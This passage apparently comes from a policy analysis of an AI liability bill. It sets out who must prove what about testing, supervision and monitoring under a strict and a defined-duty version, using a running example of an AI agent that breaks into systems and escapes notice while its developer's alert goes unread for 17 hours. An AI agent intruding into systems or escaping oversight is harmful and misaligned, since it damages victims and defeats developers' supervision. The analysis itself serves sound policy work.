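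| Whether a human directed the break-in | Victims: test instructions and log, to show that the harm falls within the bill | The same |
| Testing | Developer: dated reports for that model version | Nothing |
| Response to the results | Developer: repair records, repeat tests and probably an expert | Nothing |
| Supervision | Developer: staff rota, alert records and the person on duty | Nothing |
| What managers knew | Victims, only if they want punitive damages: messages and testimony | The same |

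The developer in the running example would lose under either version, because nobody opened its monitoring alert for more than 17 hours. The victims would not need the engineer's message about the connecting software, although that message might decide the case under the bill as introduced.

A developer that did everything right still pays under the strict version. Under the defined duty, it can prove that it did everything right and pay nothing, which leaves the victims with $2 billion in losses. When the harm far exceeds what a developer could pay, the defined duty may also give it more reason to be careful than the strict version does, as long as courts can reliably tell whether it complied.

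Both drafts keep the bill's threshold, so a freight company that was the agent's only victim would still have to prove negligence. Removing the threshold from the strict version would let the company recover its $600,000 using its own server records and the developer's log. Developers would also face many more suits over small accidents, but these suits would cost little to try and would show how often agents escape.
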